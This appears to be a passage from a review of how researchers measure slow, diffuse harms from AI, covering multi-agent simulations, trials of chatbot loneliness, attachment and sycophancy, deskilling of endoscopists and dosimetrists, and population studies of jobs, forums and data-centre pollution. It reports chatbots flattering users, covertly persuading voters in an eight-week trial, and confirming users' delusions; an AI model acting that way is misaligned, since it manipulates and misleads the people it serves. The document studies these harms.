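The other settings are a software project where not every change can go in before a deadline, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and groups that order food or book trips together. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three, each as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

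| Shared resource | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Time to test software before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Clinic calendar, with all details in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent for the group met the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

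The causes differed between the computing budget and the group orders. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with and without a block that stopped each agent from checking out until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of the reruns with the block met the request, compared with 45.5% without it.

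Some of these failures would be visible in a single agent's transcript. For example, more than half of the Claude teams' group orders included an unfounded claim about a person. But an agent that waits while others act, or runs its own user's jobs first, can look reasonable until someone adds up the group's results.

A second experiment isolates the group effect more cleanly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents share a resource and can complete at most eight jobs. The researchers added a number to each agent's instructions. In half of the groups, all nine agents saw the same number, and in the other half, each agent saw a different one. Both halves used the same set of instructions overall, but distributed them differently among the groups.

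With OpenAI's Sol model, agents in the two halves requested the resource about equally often, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But groups whose members saw the same number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups whose members saw different numbers. Agents with identical instructions presumably tend to make the same choice, so too many or too few of them request the resource at once. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this, because the request rate was almost the same in both halves. The result also depends on the model, as Haiku, a Claude model, made the same choice whatever number it saw.

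### What a simulation can and cannot establish

In a simulation, researchers can give everybody in a group an agent, run the same day again with a different arrangement, and attribute any difference in the results to the arrangement. This comparison is nearly impossible with real people, and a trial that recruits scattered individuals cannot make it.

But "worse together" means worse than one agent acting for everybody. Paliskara and colleagues did not compare the teams with people who have no AI, and four researchers dividing a budget by email might do even worse. Their scenarios also build in a conflict over resources and start from plans that a language model helped write, so the gaps are not estimates of how often real groups fail. The method can also require a lot of compute, with a single run of 74 scenarios with Opus 5 teams taking about 3.4 billion tokens.

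These simulations also end after a morning or a night, so they can reveal harm to something shared but not harm that takes years. Making them longer would not solve this, because a language model playing a student does not forget algebra when a chatbot solves the equations. The researcher would have to add a rule, such as that the student loses 1% of their remaining skill with each assignment the chatbot solves. After 50 assignments, the simulation would show a loss of about 39%, but only because of that rule. Researchers would have to study real students to find out whether the real figure is 1% or zero.

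## Following users over weeks and years

To learn whether students forget algebra when a chatbot solves their equations, researchers have to test the same students more than once. In a longitudinal trial, they measure everyone at the start and randomly assign them to different chatbots or ways of using one. They repeat the measurements at intervals and compare how much each group has changed.

Comparing users with non-users matters because people change anyway. Suppose loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, falls from 2.20 to 2.10 between January and April among people who use a chatbot, and from 2.20 to 2.00 among people who don't. Both groups become less lonely, perhaps because the weather improves, but the chatbot leaves its users 0.10 points lonelier than they would otherwise be. Researchers who followed only the users would wrongly conclude that the chatbot helped.

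Measuring people at the start also reduces the number of participants a study needs. If first and last scores correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the last. Researchers then need 36% as many people, so detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 580 people per group instead of 1,600. Measurements along the way show whether an effect is growing, levelling off or fading.

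### Loneliness and attachment

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since no group went without a chatbot. The differences between groups were tiny. People who spoke to the chatbot ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, which is about 0.05 standard deviations. People given personal topics ended it 0.03 points lonelier than people who could choose their own.

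Even these differences are uncertain, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot. People with the expressive voice chose to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. The assigned version affected how long people used the chatbot, so adjusting for that time partly undoes the random assignment.

The heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to heavy use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

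In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a behaviour rather than a product. They made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

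People liked the warm versions less as time went on but became more attached to them. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth only 4 points more. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month. A developer who compared the versions in a single session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones later and missed the growing attachment.

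After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over that period. The estimated effect on social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, was an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, which was also not statistically distinguishable from zero.

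Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who came to like the model less while becoming sadder about parting from it, which they treat as a sign of dependence, though it is not a diagnosis. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. One more person fitted it for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. This suggests that a zero average can hide a change in a minority.

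*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms whatever the user thinks. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas.

People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7) and more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot instead of to friends and family. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations, several times larger than the differences in loneliness that Fang and colleagues found.

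However, the sycophantic version had no clear effect on three of the trial's four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. People also did not spend less time with others. The dilemmas gave flattery more opportunity than usual to do harm, since they involved questionable choices such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The greater inclination to seek the chatbot's advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether such effects would grow over months or years.

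### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If small influences add up, a chatbot that nudges people for two months should influence them more than one conversation does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built.

After four weeks of ordinary chatbot use, the researchers randomly divided people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

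Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

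One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everybody's daily news and suggested economic topics to talk about, but 40% of the group still never encountered basic income. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

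Lack of exposure does not fully explain the result. Users whose earlier conversations put them in the top third for openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Among people the argument reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The influence also seems to have faded. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a separate experiment on the same platform, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

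The social media result allows a rough calculation of how far a fading influence can build up. Keeping 60% of an effect after three weeks means keeping about 84.4% each week. If every week adds a push of size *p*, and a share *r* of the earlier total survives each week, the total approaches:

total = p / (1 − r) = p / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 6.4p

The influence therefore never exceeds about six and a half weeks' worth of pushes, however long they continue. After eight weeks it would have reached 74% of that ceiling, so an effect of 0.034 would level off at about 0.046. The real ceiling could well be higher, because the rate of fading is an imprecise estimate from a different topic and exposure in the trial rose towards the end.

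Researchers should test separately for each harm whether small influences add up over time, because they accumulate without limit only if each one has a lasting effect. A user's opinion about a policy can drift back once the chatbot stops mentioning it. Attachment grew over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and it could sustain itself if attached people use the chatbot more. A skill may also keep declining while somebody doesn't practise it.

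The trial is also evidence that short tests do not always understate slow harms. The short test produced an effect ten times as large as that of eight weeks of covert persuasion, because it guaranteed that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is.

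The trial tested only one restrained instruction on one fairly obscure issue, though. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or to slant its answers on many subjects. Even with the restrained instruction, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The trial did not cover a gradual shift in opinion that nobody intends, which users might be less likely to notice.

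### Loss of skill at work

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of cancer specialists, is weaker evidence of lost expertise than Denton and colleagues' summary of it suggests. The researchers followed 42 staff of a hospital group during the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

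Planning became 15% faster. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the radiation doses, said they had become slower at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. The study had no comparison group, and most of the evidence of lost skill is self-reported.

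The study is more useful for showing how a loss might happen. One dosimetrist used to draft three or four plans by hand, but the researchers watched her stop after one or two once she had seen the AI's version. Some people took precautions. One doctor made a plan without AI every week, and a physicist's team bet coffee on who could best predict the system's output. Ehsan and colleagues would probably have missed all this without interviews, because the hospital's own figures showed only improvement.

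Studies of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, provide firmer measurements. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced Polish endoscopists did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced such a system. The share of these examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

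If AI caused that fall, the effect is serious, because a missed adenoma can later become cancer. But this was a field study without random assignment, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused it. For example, if doctors tended to use the new system on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The researchers adjusted only for differences they had recorded. The later period also contained only 648 unassisted examinations, or about 34 per doctor.

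In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
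| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their rate afterwards looks higher than before, mostly because the three doctors who started with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last period. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors hardly changed. They had gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

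Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill that lasts only while people use AI would show up in the Polish study but not the Norwegian one. That would suggest doctors can recover their skills after they stop using AI, but they could still perform worse if the system failed during a period of regular use.

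The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. Together, these studies are a good reason to watch for skill loss among endoscopists, but they do not establish that it is common.

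### Learning with solutions or hints

Beginners may be at greater risk because they can fail to learn a skill at all. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin in which novice programmers worked faster with AI but developed their skills less.

The kind of help an AI gives seems to matter a good deal. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital, reviews earlier experiments and reports that the losses were concentrated among people who got complete solutions, while people who got hints or partial answers lost less. This finding supports the metrics in ImpactBench that reward a model for making students do some of the work.

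The hospital study's first experiment also has a design that other researchers could copy. Some novices had AI only while training, some only while doing the later task, some at both stages and some at neither. Comparing the groups that did the task without AI shows what people learned from training with it. Comparing groups that trained the same way shows how much AI helps with the task. A benchmark of finished work doesn't separate these two effects.

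AI can also help people learn skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than conventionally trained ones. The evidence is weak because the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, but it is a reason not to assume that every use of AI in training causes harm.

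### Studying AI where people use it

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term effects.

| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Isolate the effect of one behaviour | People drop out, behave differently when observed, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field studies | Cover ordinary use by many kinds of people | Cannot separate AI from other causes; companies hold most of the data; risks to privacy |
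| Simulated users | Explore dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them | Become unrealistic over long periods, repeat stereotypes, and miss harms absent from the training data |

Researchers can combine these methods. Velez and colleagues assigned people at random but let them talk about whatever they liked, and so found that the subject rarely came up. Interviews like those with the cancer specialists could suggest which skill to test, and a trial could then show whether AI reduces it.

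The CIRCLE framework from Schwartz and colleagues is a procedure for studying AI in a particular workplace or school. They illustrate its six stages with a hypothetical classroom chatbot:

1. **Contextualize:** teachers, school leaders and families describe what concerns them, such as teachers and students leaving decisions to the chatbot.
2. **Identify:** evaluators turn the concern into something they can observe, and plan how to observe it.
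3. **Represent:** a varied group of people use the chatbot in realistic conditions, while automated tests run alongside.
4. **Compare:** evaluators relate what they saw to the original concern, for instance by checking how often teachers review quizzes that the chatbot wrote.
5. **Learn:** evaluators discuss the results with the people affected and explain them in plain language.
6. **Extend:** the school and its district continue to monitor use and learning, and revise the tests as conditions change.

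CIRCLE's main advantage is that the choice of harm comes from people who would notice it, rather than from whichever dataset is available. Schwartz and colleagues also recommend recruiting people who don't use AI, since it can affect them too.

But the example shows how hard the second stage is. If teachers check fewer quizzes after six months, they may have become careless, or the quizzes may have become good enough not to need checking. To tell which, evaluators would have to look at the quality of the quizzes and at what students learned. Schwartz and colleagues accept that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and many schools could not afford to do it alone.

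### Dropout, volunteers and obsolete models

None of the four randomised chatbot trials described above treated participants for more than eight weeks, and longer trials would lose more people. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. If a study lost that share of its remaining participants every three weeks, only about 5% would be left after a year. Dropout would probably slow once the least committed had left, but the people who stayed for a year would hardly be typical.

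Most of the outcomes are also self-reported. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people for six months and found that they became less confident in their ability to solve problems independently. They may have become less able, or they may have realised how much they had been relying on AI. Testing them without AI would distinguish the two. To measure attachment, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% chose to. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once.

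Trials are especially poor at detecting rare, severe harm. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of one user in 1,000 by two standard deviations and affects nobody else. Average well-being falls by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect, and a trial of 2,000 people would include about two people who were harmed. Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and none averaged more than 28 minutes. The null results on well-being are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

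The models also go out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Testing a behaviour such as flattery or warmth, as Ibrahim's and Kirk's teams both did, partly addresses this, because the results can remain relevant after a particular model is no longer in use.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models on how much they seek a relationship with the user. On a scale where 0 is their test model's normal behaviour and 1 is its warmest version, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. In the month-long trial, attachment peaked at about 0.5 and was lower at 1, so making a typical model moderately warmer might increase attachment, but making it much warmer might not. A developer could score a new model in an afternoon and use those results to estimate its effect. This assumes that equally warm models affect people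 equally, but the trial's model was much smaller than the leading models.

Researchers could also test a standing panel of people every few months for years, whichever models those people use, and recruit replacements for those who leave. The panel would outlast any single model and could show whether skills recover, level off or keep declining. Its members would choose their own AI tools, so the panel alone could not show that AI caused any change in their skills. To test that, researchers could run randomized trials within the panel. For example, they could give some students, chosen at random, a hints-only chatbot for one school term and test everyone again a year later.

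Denton and colleagues warn that panels are hard to scale and that their results usually arrive too late to influence how developers build a model. Panels would be more informative if participants donated their chat records, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as an alternative to data held by companies. Researchers could then check whether the students whose skills declined had been getting solutions or hints.

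## Measuring harm across a whole population

Trials of individual users are too small to find a harm that affects one person in 1,000, and they cannot detect damage that users and non-users share. To find either, researchers need records of whole populations, such as a company's chat logs, a country's payrolls or the emissions of its power stations. But nobody randomly assigned the people in these records to use AI or go without it, so it is harder than in a trial to tell what AI caused.

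### Counting troubled conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of each of three problems. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The table converts the shares into numbers of people, based on that figure and on the 1.2 billion users of September 2026.

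| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | People among 800 million | People among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed. Adding up the rows would overcount, because some people show more than one sign. Among 800 million users, between 1.2 million and 2.96 million show at least one of the three signs.

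Small errors in detection can greatly change such estimates. Suppose that 700 in every million users have signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. For every million users, it would flag 630 correctly and 999 wrongly. The measured share would be 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI describes this trade-off but does not publish its classifiers' error rates, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

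The estimates also say nothing about cause, since some of these people would have been in crisis without a chatbot.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 to see how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and a stronger one rated this risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

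Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time of the study, puts the rates at 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The number of people involved may be smaller, because someone who spends all day discussing a conspiracy may account for several of those conversations.

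Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm as well as potential harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret a message often don't return to tell the chatbot.

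The classifiers can miss or misjudge cases in several ways:

- The first screening keeps almost 90% of the conversations that show at least moderate problems or risk factors, so it loses a little over 10%.
- The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level matters a lot when severe cases are rare. Moderate potential for false beliefs occurs in about 1 conversation in 245. If the model wrongly rated 5% of those as severe, they would add 0.02 percentage points, which is over a quarter of the severe rate.
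- The model reads each conversation on its own, so it cannot see dependence that builds up over fifty ordinary ones.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also excludes a loss of skill unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their figures would probably not include the radiologist who gets worse at reading scans.

User ratings would be a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to regret what they had done, but people who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly because they did not know that anything had gone wrong.

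A company could go further and try to estimate users' loneliness or well-being from what they write, without sending out questionnaires. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this approach but warn that without careful validation such estimates are only weak approximations.

### Comparing places, firms and periods

Chat logs cover only people who use the chatbot, so researchers look for effects on everyone else by comparing places, firms or periods with more and less AI. Suppose posts on a programming site fall from 100 a day to 69 after a chatbot appears, while posts on a similar site in a country where few people can use the chatbot fall from 100 to 92. If posts on the first site would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion as on the second, the first site has 25% fewer posts than it would have had without the chatbot (69 ÷ 92 = 0.75).

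Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs used this method in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these other sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of posts did not noticeably change, so the decline was not limited to poor questions.

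Anyone can read Stack Overflow, so a programmer who has never used a chatbot is also worse off when other people stop posting there. A trial that asked scattered individuals to give up ChatGPT would not have detected this harm.

Some other event could have affected Stack Overflow but not its counterparts. For example, Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, which would itself reduce posting. The war in Ukraine may also have changed how much Russian programmers posted, in either direction. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, which would make the two groups more alike and the estimate too small. The researchers call 25% a lower bound for that sort of reason. It is also unclear how much harm was done, since the people who stopped posting presumably got faster answers in private, though those answers were not added to the public record.

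The best evidence on the diversity of writing comes from experiments that measure a whole set of texts instead of each text alone. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays without help, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. The added similarity came mostly from the model's text, while the text people wrote themselves was as varied as in essays written without help.

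That result suggests that how a company trains its model matters, not just whether people use AI. But the results of an essay experiment may not hold for a whole culture. Everyone in a group used the same model on the same topics, whereas the public uses many models for many purposes, which should preserve some variety. Researchers could compare published writing from before and after 2022, but they would have to separate AI's influence from changes in fashion and in what publishers want.

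Entry-level jobs are the most disputed case. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

Employment in exposed occupations can fall by 13% relative to other occupations even if fewer than 13% of the exposed jobs disappear. If employment went from 100 to 94 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 108 in the others, the relative fall would be 13%, but the exposed occupations would have lost only 6% of their jobs.

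The timing also fits other explanations. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms. This makes the other explanations less likely, but a firm short of money may well stop hiring beginners first, even if AI plays no part in the decision.

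Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) combines surveys with official records for 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, and rules out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. The two results may both be right. The average effect on workers who already have jobs can be zero while firms hire fewer beginners, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones. Both studies cover only the first few years of chatbots.

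All these comparisons need a less exposed group. If AI-written articles lower trust in the news in every country at once, comparing countries will show no effect, and a trial would show none for the same reason.

### Why incident databases miss gradual harm

An incident database records individual events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which takes its entries mostly from news reports and has collected well over 1,000 since 2020. One entry covers the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, an event that suits a database because it has a date, a place where the image spread and a measurable drop in the stock market.

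A gradual loss of trust in online sources has no date, no victim who could report it and no single system to name. The OECD's definition of an AI incident allows for a "series of events", so somebody could report a slow harm afterwards, but they would first have to notice it by other means.

The database also misses most small events. In about 720 (0.048%) of the Claude conversations sampled from a single week, somebody seemed to have adopted a false belief. Hardly any of these can have reached a newspaper. The number of entries is also a bad measure of whether harm is growing, because it depends on how many incidents journalists report. If they report 1 incident in 100 one year and 1 in 50 the next, the count doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same.

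Incident reports are more useful for discovering harms than for measuring them. Reports of people whose long conversations with AI had ended badly appeared before anyone had estimated how often chatbots encourage delusions. Sharma and colleagues cite such reports as a reason for their study.

### From electricity to deaths to dollars

Pollution from data centres is also gradual and spread over many people, but researchers can estimate it because each link from the power station to the patient is well studied. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, which they have since revised, apply to American data centres the method that economists developed for whole industries:

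1. **Electricity.** Data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2023. The team divides this among 14 regions of the electricity grid.
2. **Emissions.** If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, the team attributes 5% of the pollution from its power stations to them. It adds diesel backup generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow.
3. **Spread.** COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates how much the emissions raise fine particles and ozone in each county.
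4. **Health.** COBRA converts the pollution into illnesses and deaths. The high estimate assumes that one extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre raises death rates by about 1.1%, and the low one about 0.6%. The result is 433 deaths, with a range from 320 to 546.
5. **Money.** COBRA gives each death and illness a dollar value. The total is $6.67 billion, with a range from $5.03 billion to $8.32 billion.

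That is about $47 per American household, but the worst-affected county bears about seven times the average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, partly because its coal-fired power stations supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

The published range doesn't cover all the uncertainty. It reflects low and high estimates of the health effects, but not the uncertainty in COBRA's emissions data, which assume the regulations of May 2018. Han and colleagues call the result a first-order approximation and warn against using it to assign responsibility for any one person's illness. They also estimate that data centres account for about 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in American power stations, factories, buildings and homes.

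In *Overestimating data center public health costs*, Mytton criticised the first version of the study, from December 2024, mainly for assuming that backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. He took this to mean that they run for 10% of the year, or about 36 days, and called it a thirtyfold overestimate. But permits can limit generators to far fewer hours than a full year, so 10% of permitted emissions can mean much less than 36 days of running. The current version of the study cites a Virginia state report that generators there emitted about 7% of their permitted amounts in 2023. Using 7% everywhere would lower the study's total by only about $0.15 billion.

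Mytton's criticism of the electricity demand forecast was stronger. In their first version, Han and colleagues took the forecast from a McKinsey paper with unexplained assumptions. Mytton preferred the range in a government-funded report, 325 to 580 TWh by 2028, which they now use.

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) provides a second estimate, which gives some idea of how much the method matters. It used data on about 2,800 individual data centres and included greenhouse gases.

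| | Han and colleagues | Muller |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 |
| Electricity used | 176 TWh | 251 TWh |
| Damage from air pollution | $6.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Air pollution damage per megawatt-hour | $38 | $18 |
| Damage from greenhouse gases | Not included | $20.0 billion |

Han and colleagues' figure for air pollution per unit of electricity is twice Muller's, partly because the two value harm differently. Han and colleagues' total comes to about $15 million per death, including the cost of illnesses, while Muller counts only deaths and values each at about $10 million. With Muller's valuation method, Han and colleagues' figure for power stations would fall to about $23 per megawatt-hour. Muller's more recent data on power stations may explain some of the remaining difference.

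Both studies use average emissions. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, a 2026 paper, describes the alternative, marginal emissions, which are the change in emissions when demand rises slightly. Suppose half of a region's electricity comes from nuclear power and half from gas. On average, a megawatt-hour causes half the emissions of one from gas. But if the nuclear plant already runs at full power, any extra electricity for a new data centre comes from gas, so the marginal emissions are twice the average. The average is a reasonable way to divide existing emissions among the grid's users, but the marginal figure is the one to use when deciding whether to build a data centre.

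Both totals include more than the cost of AI, because data centres also store photographs, run websites and mine cryptocurrency. Muller attributes about a quarter of the damage to 121 cryptocurrency mines. He borrows an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use, which gives a cost of $3.7 billion, but he says that a precise share cannot yet be determined. If the true share were 30%, the cost would double.

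He also compares this cost with possible benefits. The damage would be about 2.4% of the gain if AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, and about 12% if AI raised it by only 0.1%. On these figures, the pollution alone is a weak argument against AI, though a good argument for cleaner electricity. The comparison does not show whether the people who breathe the pollution share in the gain.

The US government has moved away from this kind of accounting. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the EPA decided in January to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered past values too uncertain. ABC News (2026) reported that the agency's head told critics it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. The values are uncertain, but a wide range would show that better than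 a blank, which people may read as zero when the same table still lists the costs of regulation in dollars.

### Forecasts and expert panels

Some harms are too recent for any of these methods to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may already be serious. This second edition of the report draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

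Forecasting works best when researchers already know how the cause leads to the harm. Han and colleagues take two scenarios for electricity use in 2028, run the same five steps again, and get health costs of $11.7 billion or $20.9 billion. One can also check such a forecast early. Electricity use rose from 176 TWh in 2023 to 251 TWh in 2025, if one combines the two studies' figures. Growth at the same rate would bring it to about 425 TWh by 2028, near the middle of the range. (The studies measured electricity differently, so this is a rough check.)

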